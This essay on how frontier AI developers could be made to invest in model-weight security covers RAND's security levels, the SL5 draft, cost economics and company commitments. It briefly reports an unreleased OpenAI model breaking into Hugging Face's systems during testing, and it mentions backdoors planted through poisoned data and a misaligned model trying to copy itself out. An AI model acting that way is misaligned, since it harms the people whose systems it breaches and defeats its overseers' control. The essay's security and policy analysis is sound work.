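# How frontier AI developers could be made to invest in security, and who would pay

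## What has to be protected, from whom, and how well is it protected now?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. For them, security means protecting those models and the know-how behind them from theft, tampering and sabotage. Few other technology firms face the same opposition. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment listed AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services. Strong protection is slow and expensive to build, and some of it requires powers that private firms don't have. This has led to a debate over who could make the developers invest more (governments, customers, insurers, investors or other developers) and who should pay.

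### What a developer holds

The most valuable single item to protect is the file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND that gave most later work its vocabulary, explains that weights condense all the computing power, data and refinements of method that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra; two years later, Gekker and colleagues write of billions of dollars in research and development. A thief avoids this spending but still needs computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

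A developer cannot recover stolen weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but a copy of the weights works as well on the thief's machines as on the developer's, and the developer cannot monitor it, limit its use or shut it off. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Thiergart added that a thief can remove the model's safety training. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

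Training methods are also worth stealing, and they are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to get at them. Weights run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal. An insight into how to train a better model may fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen, and people who know it can take it with them when they change jobs. A rival who obtains it still has to pay for a training run, but may avoid many failed experiments.

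Developers also have to protect their source code and user data (the prompts, files and account details that customers provide). The surest way to protect user data is to keep less of it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

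An attacker may also want to corrupt a model rather than steal it. Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the attacker knows how to trigger. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants one in peacetime for use in a war. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more important once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. If two countries are equally advanced at that point, neither has much left to steal from the other, but sabotage that delays one of them by weeks could decide which comes out ahead.

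### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale measures security by the attacker it can withstand. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of reaching a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) consists of the controls needed against one class, plus all the controls of the levels below it.

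| Level | Attacker it should stop | Controls that mark the step |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files; basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; encryption keys in a dedicated management system; compulsory outside security reviews |
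| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme to detect malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that shield the weights while in use; source-code audits of the hardware |
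| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of defence |

The first two levels require ordinary security measures, applied thoroughly. SL2 still doesn't cover the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks remaining at that level. At SL3, the developer also guards against its own staff, who can work with the weights only through software that makes copying them out difficult. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

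At SL4 the opponents are states. They may hold large numbers of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so at critical points RAND no longer relies on software alone and puts the decisive limits in hardware. One such limit is a cap on outgoing data. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who controlled every computer inside would still need about 230 days to copy them out. The same cap allows about 17,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but tight for a service with millions of users. This may be part of why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the cap. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

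The upper levels of the scale are less settled than the table suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently achievable, and that implementing all of its measures would probably require help from the national security community. It also presents its lists of measures as benchmarks to inform a security team's judgement, not as a complete standard.

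### How long it takes

Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company can use private money to reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three. They think SL5 would take at least five years and require active government support, because a company cannot run its own counterintelligence service or designate a protected site. They show no calculation behind these numbers, which are best read as informed judgement. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and the paper discloses this interest.

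The SL5 Task Force works to a shorter timetable. Thiergart leads this non-profit effort with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Since March 2025 it has gathered about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. It aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that they could reach it within six months of deciding to. Nevo, who is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, proposes a government-led sprint of two to three years towards the same kind of option. These dates conflict less with the longer timetable than they seem to, because having the option means that the shielded buildings, the right chips and the vetted staff are in place or nearly so, while running a frontier company at SL5 every day is a further step. On either timetable, a developer that waits until it needs SL5 before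 starting work will get it years too late.

### What the SL5 specification contains so far

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out version 0.1 of the task force's specification. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is written mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose model is worth more for in-house research than for subscription sales.

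Their design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Within it are "weight enclaves", small zones that hold the only machines with direct access to the protected models. Each enclave is in a single facility. Code enters only after someone has tested and cryptographically signed it, and a physical bottleneck restricts what can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider isolated network. The draft treats a misaligned or compromised model as another insider who might try to copy itself out, but leaves the specific defences to a later version.

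The draft lists three problems that it does not solve. Private vetting of staff may never be good enough against a state that recruits or plants employees. Nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated adversary. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure. If so, a developer that spreads one training run over several sites would have to move data between them on physical drives or abandon the arrangement.

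Version 0.1 is also deliberately incomplete. It covers only requirements with long lead times, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The task force has not yet mapped SL5 against the baseline for classified military cloud systems. A company planning a data centre could use the draft now, but an auditor could not use it as a full checklist. Gekker and colleagues say RAND is still working on its own SL5 specifications. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, extended the scale to training methods by adding five parallel "insight security levels".

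### What the higher levels cost

Buildings and hardware are the most visible expense. The SL5 draft adopts the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, which call for a continuous enclosure, no windows unless a safety code requires them, shielding against stray radio signals, and interlocking double doors at every entrance. Chips take longer to secure because new security features take years to develop, so a developer has to press its suppliers for them long before it needs them. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the protection of a model in memory still depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist someone who physically attacks the chip.

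Vetting staff also costs money and strains goodwill. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with interviews of candidates and their referees for the top two. Only staff in the highest tier may enter the protected zones without an escort, and even they may not go in alone. A government clearance goes deeper, examining finances, foreign contacts and travel, and in some cases false answers carry legal penalties. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry. She also points out that a very high share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them hold posts nobody else could fill.

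Developers may object most to slower research. Inside a weight enclave, engineers can't write a few lines of code and run them on the model to see what happens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting training methods at the top two levels could mean limiting remote work, travel and everyday communication, and dividing researchers into groups that know little of one another's work. Thiergart thinks that compartments as strict as those of US intelligence agencies would reduce productivity by an unacceptable amount. Experts also disagree about how many people should have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a large reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease the conflict between security and research, because researchers who can query a model through a narrow channel often don't need to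 read the weight file.

A developer that adopted SL5 might also lose its customers, because a model on an isolated network cannot easily answer questions from the internet. Thiergart lists whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5 as an unsolved problem, and RAND called for more research on it.

Too few cost figures have been published to show whether strong security is affordable or ruinous. Nevo, who doubts that the market alone will produce enough security, wants government and industry to build full-scale SL5 data centres together, and writes that these would need tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of that would pay for security and how much any very large AI data centre would cost anyway. There seems to be no public estimate for SL3 or SL4, and developers do not appear to publish what they spend.

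### How secure the developers are now

Outsiders also have to guess how secure the developers are now. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the companies at roughly SL3. Neither estimate rests on a published audit. The essay does point to some measures above SL3. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a rule that only approved programs may run, which belongs to SL4, and caps on outgoing data, although the network enforces those caps and SL4 requires hardware to do it. If SL3 is about right, the companies can probably hold off criminals and most dishonest employees, but they should not expect to hold off a capable state that is seriously trying.

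The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights as of December 2025, and none of the incidents described below changes that. But weights could have been stolen without the public, or even the developer, knowing. A competent thief would copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner would not notice. Many of the national security specialists whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of that calibre stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

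Other assets have leaked. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. A US jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, for China's benefit. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In March a misconfigured website system revealed a model called Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access. This let them use the model, which falls well short of having its weights, but Anthropic had chosen to release it only to a limited circle.

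On 9 October 2026, in one of two further incidents that month, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to "OpenAI employee arrested..." (TechSpot, October 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI's statement addresses the asset that the device was least likely to capture, because a hidden device in a meeting room can't record terabytes of numbers but can record people discussing plans and training methods.

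Later in the month a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents found paths into systems for sales, human resources and IT. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The link to Musk matters because he controls a competitor of Anthropic. Cathedral says that its agents reached salary records and internal messages (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that no weights, source code or conversations were exposed. It accused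 Cathedral of overstating the risk and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, under which outsiders may test its systems for flaws. Cathedral answered that it had followed research standards.

By Anthropic's account, the intrusion did not touch the defences around the weights, so it reveals little about them. It is relevant to the claim that developers have reached SL3, because RAND expects suppliers at that level to be as secure as the developer. Salary records and private messages can also help a foreign intelligence service decide which employee to bribe or blackmail, and RAND lists both methods as ways to reach the weights. Cathedral is a start-up whose agents needed half a day for the intrusion, and RAND cautioned in 2024 that its estimates of what each class of attacker could do might change substantially over time.

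## Would AI companies buy enough security if left alone?

A developer that stops at around SL3 may have a good reason. Each further layer of protection tends to cost more than the last, and at some point another dollar of security prevents less than a dollar of loss. A modest security level therefore doesn't by itself show that a company spends too little. Whether it spends too little depends on whose losses it counts when it decides where to stop.

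### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists often analyse this decision with a model that Gordon and Loeb set out in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm has one set of information to protect and chooses an amount z to spend on extra security. If it spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z, v). L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. A frontier developer can take attempts for granted, so in its case L is simply the loss. The firm wants to minimise its total cost, which is the money it spends plus the expected loss that remains:

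total cost = z + S(z, v)L

Gordon and Loeb assume that extra spending always lowers the risk, but by less with each dollar. The firm should therefore stop where the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. Putting a figure on that point requires a formula for how quickly spending lowers the risk. One of the simplest is

S(z, v) = v / (az + 1)

where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. Setting the derivative of total cost to zero gives

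1 − avL / (az + 1)² = 0, and so z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If avL is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing more on security. Above that threshold, the best amount of extra spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss, because each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

The model's best-known result is a limit on security spending. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. The formula above belongs to one of these families, and its own limit is 25%. They left open whether the 37% limit held generally, and later counterexamples showed that it doesn't. Hausken published the first ones, which departed considerably from the original assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept to those assumptions and constructed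 cases in which the firm should spend almost 50% of the expected loss. After dropping one technical condition, on how smoothly the risk falls, he constructed cases in which the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 article, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the original result to many more functions.

The ceiling is a fair rule of thumb for security that improves a little with every dollar, but it works poorly for projects that achieve little until they are complete. SL5 is partly such a project, because a network with one forgotten outside connection is not isolated. Gordon and Loeb assume that extra security has no fixed costs, and they say that a large enough fixed cost would lead the firm to invest nothing.

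### A worked example

Suppose v is 0.2 and a is 0.5 per billion dollars, so the first $2 billion of spending halves the risk. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either one for a real developer.

If a theft would cost the company $100 billion, then avL is 10 and the best choice for the company is to spend about $4.3 billion, which reduces the risk from 20% to 6.3%. If the same theft would cost society $1,000 billion, including the company's own loss, then avL is 100 and the best amount for society is $18 billion, which reduces the risk to 2%.

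Spending the missing $13.7 billion would cut society's expected loss from $63 billion to $20 billion, but only a tenth of that saving would go to the company. If the company spent the full $18 billion anyway, its total cost, including the remaining risk, would be $20 billion, the same as with no extra security at all.

The gap widens when protection is expensive. Defences against state agencies may provide far less safety per dollar than defences against criminals, so *a* is divided by ten in the last two rows of the table.

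| Protection per billion dollars (a) | Loss that counts | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The company's, $100 billion | $4.3 billion | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | Society's, $1,000 billion | $18 billion | 2% |
| 0.05 | The company's, $100 billion | Nothing extra | 20% |
| 0.05 | Society's, $1,000 billion | $43 billion | 6.3% |

When protection is expensive, the company buys none of it, although society would be willing to pay $43 billion. The model's most useful lesson for AI may be that a company left alone might buy a sensible amount of ordinary security but none of the expensive kind.

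Applying Gordon and Loeb's model to frontier AI stretches it beyond its stated purpose. They excluded national assets and catastrophic losses because they assumed a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes. Someone who dreads a catastrophe would pay more than their formula recommends to avoid one. If the theft of an AI model could be catastrophic, the table's figures for society are probably too low.

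### Why the company's loss is smaller than society's

Most of the difference in the example comes from harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves who obtain a model lack a developer's reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful with it.

US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break some of the encryption standards protecting financial systems and national security information, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), an early December 2026 summary of *Financial Times* reporting. A thief who obtained this software could use it against any bank or agency that relies on those standards, and the developer would bear very little of the damage.

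Gordon and Loeb later worked with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou on *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). They added outsiders' losses to L and found that the firm should then spend more, by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. In the example above, outsiders have a 20% chance of losing $900 billion, an expected loss of $180 billion. The shortfall could therefore not exceed about $66 billion, and it is actually $13.7 billion. Such a limit could help a government decide how much extra security it can reasonably demand, although the exceptions to the original ceiling presumably apply here too.

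The same problem arises outside AI. The US Council of Economic Advisers (2018) warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment in cybersecurity" across the private sector. Gekker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SL5, arguing that each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last, while everyone shares the national security benefit.

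A developer's customers may also lose out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Its cost formula is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. The provider may invest too little in safety because it negotiates its fee with each customer and so captures only part of what the customers gain. The paper studies everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The result probably applies to stolen customer data, but we can infer little from it about stolen weights.

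Externalities can also push spending too high. If thieves want any frontier model and go for the least protected one, a developer that improves its defences sends the thieves to a competitor, and developers may spend more than is good for them as a group. This could happen with criminals who have limited time. It seems less likely with a leading state agency, which has the resources to attack every developer.

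Another part of the gap would remain even if the law made developers pay for all the harm from a theft, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A developer worth $100 billion and liable for $1,000 billion would go bankrupt long before paying in full, so its owners would treat the loss as $100 billion and spend the same $4.3 billion on security as before.

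This limit matters less for the largest developers. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for investors by the research firm PitchBook, examines what could justify a valuation of $965 billion. In the worked example, a fully liable company with that much to lose would spend $17.6 billion on security, close to the $18 billion that would be best for society. The limit would still matter for smaller developers, and for harms far above a trillion dollars. If society stood to lose $10 trillion, the right amount would be $61 billion, but the company would still spend only $17.6 billion. The company also might not be able to pay victims its full valuation, because that value depends on expected profits, which a disastrous theft could destroy just as the claims arrived. But full liability is hypothetical, and for now the company would spend too little mostly because it doesn't bear the harm to outsiders.

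### Do companies have reason enough of their own?

Many people in the industry would reject the assumption that a developer loses only a tenth of what society loses. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, says that for many providers the trained model is the whole product, and that a competitor with a stolen copy could serve it at negligible extra cost, wiping out the provider's advantage. If so, the company would lose nearly its entire value, and for a company the size of Anthropic the shortfall in the example would almost disappear.

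In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for War on the Rocks, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) attributes a political version of the argument to AI companies, their lobbyists and policymakers who put innovation first. They argue that companies already want to avoid Chinese domination and technical catastrophes, so heavy regulation would add little. But a company can sincerely want to prevent these outcomes and still spend too little on doing so, because of the same externality. The developer bears the cost of keeping a model away from a hostile state, while the whole country benefits.

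The commercial version of the argument is stronger, but it applies best when the thief is a business rival. An intelligence service would more likely use a stolen model in secret, for cyber operations or its own research, and the developer might lose no customers. Even a rival would get only one model, without the staff and computers needed to produce the next. The company's reputation may not suffer either. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, points out in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a hack, in which case users and national security suffer but the company does not. A theft by a state probably harms the developer much less than it harms everyone else, and states are the attackers that current defences are least able to stop.

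Companies' current security is weak evidence of whether they would buy enough if left alone. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences are insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). But the company in the worked example also remains exposed after spending exactly the right amount for itself. A break-in shows only that the risk was above zero, as it is for every company in the model.

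Some security gaps are hard to explain even if companies act only in their own interest. Arnold cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. A developer whose data centre stops working loses revenue, so it has a strong commercial reason to prevent such attacks. If these gaps persist, either the fix is far more expensive than the attack or companies misjudge their own interests. Brundage suspects that companies are partly misjudging their interests, because security slows people down now, a major incident would slow them down much more later, and people are poor at planning for the long term.

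### Is protection against states worth buying at all?

Underinvestment is a problem only if more investment would help. Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think that AI developers can't keep out sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research so much that the security wouldn't be worth it. He takes them seriously. An attacker needs to succeed only once. The sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant with the Stuxnet virus reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and it worked even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect the plant.

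He also thinks the direct cost of security matters less than the delay it causes. When he wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A single company could not accept a measure that slowed its research by half, or that annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Security therefore costs the company more than it costs society. If a cautious developer loses customers to a faster one, it counts the lost sales as a cost of security, but much of that business has only moved to the competitor.

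The doomers' position has a counterpart in Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, S = v^(az+1). Under it, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should give up on it. In one of their numerical examples, investment pays only if the vulnerability v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Their example of information at the upper end is the fact that a company is trying to sell one of its divisions, which can leak through so many people that guarding it is hardly worthwhile.

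Brundage in effect treats most training methods as hopeless to protect, because they leak so easily by word of mouth. He thinks model weights are worth guarding, since the files are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them.

His precedents are only partly convincing. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and detonated it in a city, although he concedes that there have been close calls. But warheads, unlike frontier models, don't have to serve millions of customers every day. The cryptographic keys that secure internet traffic are a closer match, since billions of people rely on them and the most valuable ones are well guarded. A key is small enough to stay inside a single sealed device, though, whereas a frontier model has to run on many chips at once.

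Brundage proposes the goal of making it much more expensive to steal a model than to recreate it. That goal gets harder to meet as models become more expensive to develop. The draft SL5 specification assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion, but developing a frontier model now costs billions. A state might therefore find theft worthwhile even if it had to spend several times the $1 billion. A state that can't buy enough advanced chips to train such a model may be unable to recreate it at any price.

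Brundage is most persuasive on cost. Better security can also be more convenient, as it was with single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many systems. Nobody knows how much cheaper protecting model weights could become, because few have tried to make it cheaper, and Brundage wants governments and companies to share the expense of finding out.

In the worked example, making security cheaper could achieve as much as a strict rule, at a tenth of the cost. When protection is expensive, society has to get the company to spend $43 billion to bring the risk down to 6.3%. If protection were ten times cheaper, the company would voluntarily spend $4.3 billion and reach the same 6.3%. But companies will also underinvest in finding cheaper methods, because a developer that discovers one helps its competitors as much as itself.

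### How rivals and open models affect the value of guarding weights

Protecting a model's weights benefits a developer less if others will soon have an equally good model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others catch up with the help of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers and doesn't require stealing weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported one way distillation might become cheaper. Researchers at Xint found that a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction let them move reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers, from one model to another.

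The case for very expensive security is weaker when others can catch up quickly, because a secret that will lose its value in six months is worth less protection than one that will last two years. Suppose the losses in the worked example assume a two-year lead and shrink in proportion to the lead. If others catch up in six months instead, the company's loss falls to $25 billion and society's to $250 billion. The company should then spend about $1.2 billion, down from $4.3 billion, and society would want it to spend $8 billion, down from $18 billion. The company's figure falls proportionally more, so society would want nearly seven times what the company would choose, up from about four times.

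Losses from a theft may not shrink in proportion, though. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders can repair those flaws in the months before others have the same capability. A theft at the start of that period could do much of the damage, even if an open model of equal strength appeared six months later.

The models that matter most may also be the hardest to imitate. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a model that a company uses only for its own research is much less exposed to it. Brundage adds that people often overstate what distillation can do. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and he had seen no proof that it did, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects that attackers will still want the actual weights in some cases. It also makes sense to learn how to protect weights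 before knowing exactly which ones will be worth protecting.

### How strict, and how soon?

Arnold wants the strictest protection for a small class of models. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, he would require transparency and safety evaluations, along with state-enforced secrecy for their most sensitive assets. Developers of high-risk models would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearances, and the government would classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The criteria for high-risk models would include their capacity for strategic planning and autonomous decisions, and their usefulness for both civilian and military purposes.

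Sorting models by risk fits the economics well, because the right amount of spending depends on the potential loss. Arnold's plan is weakest in its treatment of training methods, which it would make state secrets. Brundage expects most attempts to keep them secret to fail or to cost too much. Like Thiergart, he doubts that an industry with so many foreign staff could require security clearances for everyone. Arnold's requirement covers only high-risk models, but the best researchers work on those models. If Brundage is right, a government that followed Arnold's plan exactly could damage the lead it was trying to protect. A narrower version, with military-grade protection for the weights and ordinary commercial secrecy for most of the methods, would avoid much of this problem.

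AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, sees less urgency than Arnold. It considers strong security unnecessary for now but, like the SL5 Task Force, wants companies to have the option of SL5 before they need it. It expects them to need it once AI systems help a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would. If a competitor could immediately steal such a system, the developer would lose its lead and could not slow down for safety without falling behind. AI Lab Watch also expects AI to speed up some security work soon, so it recommends that companies start with the tasks AI can't speed up much.

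This schedule would spare companies years of slower research while the danger was still moderate. But somebody has to recognise when to switch. The encryption findings of late 2026 suggest that a capability worth stealing can arrive through a mathematical discovery, before AI has made anyone's staff ten times faster. A company that watched only for faster research could miss such a capability.

Companies also have little incentive to prepare for a switch to SL5 that they don't intend to make. AI Lab Watch observes that adopting SL5 alone would make a company less competitive, and that companies therefore don't plan to do so. A developer will prepare only if it expects a government or an agreement with its competitors to make everyone switch, or if somebody else pays for the preparation.

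AI Lab Watch also asks each company to state publicly what level of security would be appropriate if it had no competitors, and to say so whenever it falls short of that level. This would cost companies almost nothing, and their answers would show how much of the shortfall they attribute to competition.

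## Can AI companies hold one another to a standard?

Two developers can both want strong security and still end up without it. Suppose each must choose without knowing the other's choice. If both adopt strong security, they both slow down, so neither falls behind, and each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, both move quickly but their models are easy to steal, and each gets 1. If only one does, it falls behind and gets 0, while its faster rival gets 4.

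| | Rival adopts strong security | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts strong security | Firm 3, rival 3 | Firm 0, rival 4 |
| Firm skips it | Firm 4, rival 0 | Firm 1, rival 1 |

The firm gains a point by skipping the investment whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival invests, 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't). The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by investing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma applies only to the expensive layers of security, since a developer has its own reasons to buy the cheap ones.

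The payoffs are invented, but moving first can raise a company's costs and delay its research. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that stronger security had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research.

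### What would change the outcome

One remedy is a shared standard with a fine for breaking it. Suppose an inspector fines any firm F points for skipping security. Skipping then yields 4 − F or 1 − F, and adopting is better in both cases once F exceeds 1. If the inspector catches only a fraction q of offenders, qF must exceed 1, so if half of them go uncaught, the fine must be above 2 points. If nobody can check, q is zero and no fine is large enough.

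The firms could also each promise to adopt strong security if the other makes the same promise. If both sign, each gets 3. If only one signs, neither has to adopt strong security and each gets 1, so a firm loses nothing by signing. The promise still has to be checkable, because a firm that signs and then secretly skips the security gets 4.

Without an outside enforcer, the firms have to punish each other. Suppose they play one round per generation of models, and each cooperates until it discovers that the other has cheated, after which both skip for good. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next round relative to the present one. A firm that cheats for n rounds before its rival notices gets 4 in each of them and 1 in every round afterwards. Honesty pays if

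3 ≥ 4(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ, which simplifies to δⁿ ≥ 1/3

If a firm values each round at 0.7 times the one before (δ = 0.7), it does better by being honest when its rival would notice cheating within three rounds (0.7³ is 0.343), but not when noticing would take four (0.7⁴ is 0.240). Fast detection therefore matters a great deal, but rivals can't easily see whether a developer has really limited access to its weights. A firm that expects the next model to decide the whole race gives later rounds almost no weight, so even perfect inspection would not keep it honest.

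Real agreements would also need more than two parties. A developer outside the agreement, in China for example, could become the faster rival and give the members a reason to leave.

### What the companies have promised so far

Most of the industry's existing promises are in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say which safeguards they will have at each level of model capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

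The table lists what five developers promise on security. It draws on the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI is now rewriting. The other entries come from the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

| Developer | Capability that triggers the promise | Security promised |
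|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, Anthropic's own standard |
| Anthropic | Automation of the company's AI research | Ambitious security research projects and central logs of critical development work, but no set level |
| OpenAI | "High", such as automating attacks on reasonably well-protected systems | Controls that meet OpenAI's own High standard |
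| OpenAI | "Critical", such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | About SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration of AI research; full automation of it | About SL3; about SL4 |
| Meta | Help with catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks | Access for a small group only, with protection against hacking and theft |
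| xAI | None specified | Enough to stop theft by a motivated attacker that is not a state |

None of the five promises SL5. Google DeepMind went furthest by tying SL4 to a capability, but warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

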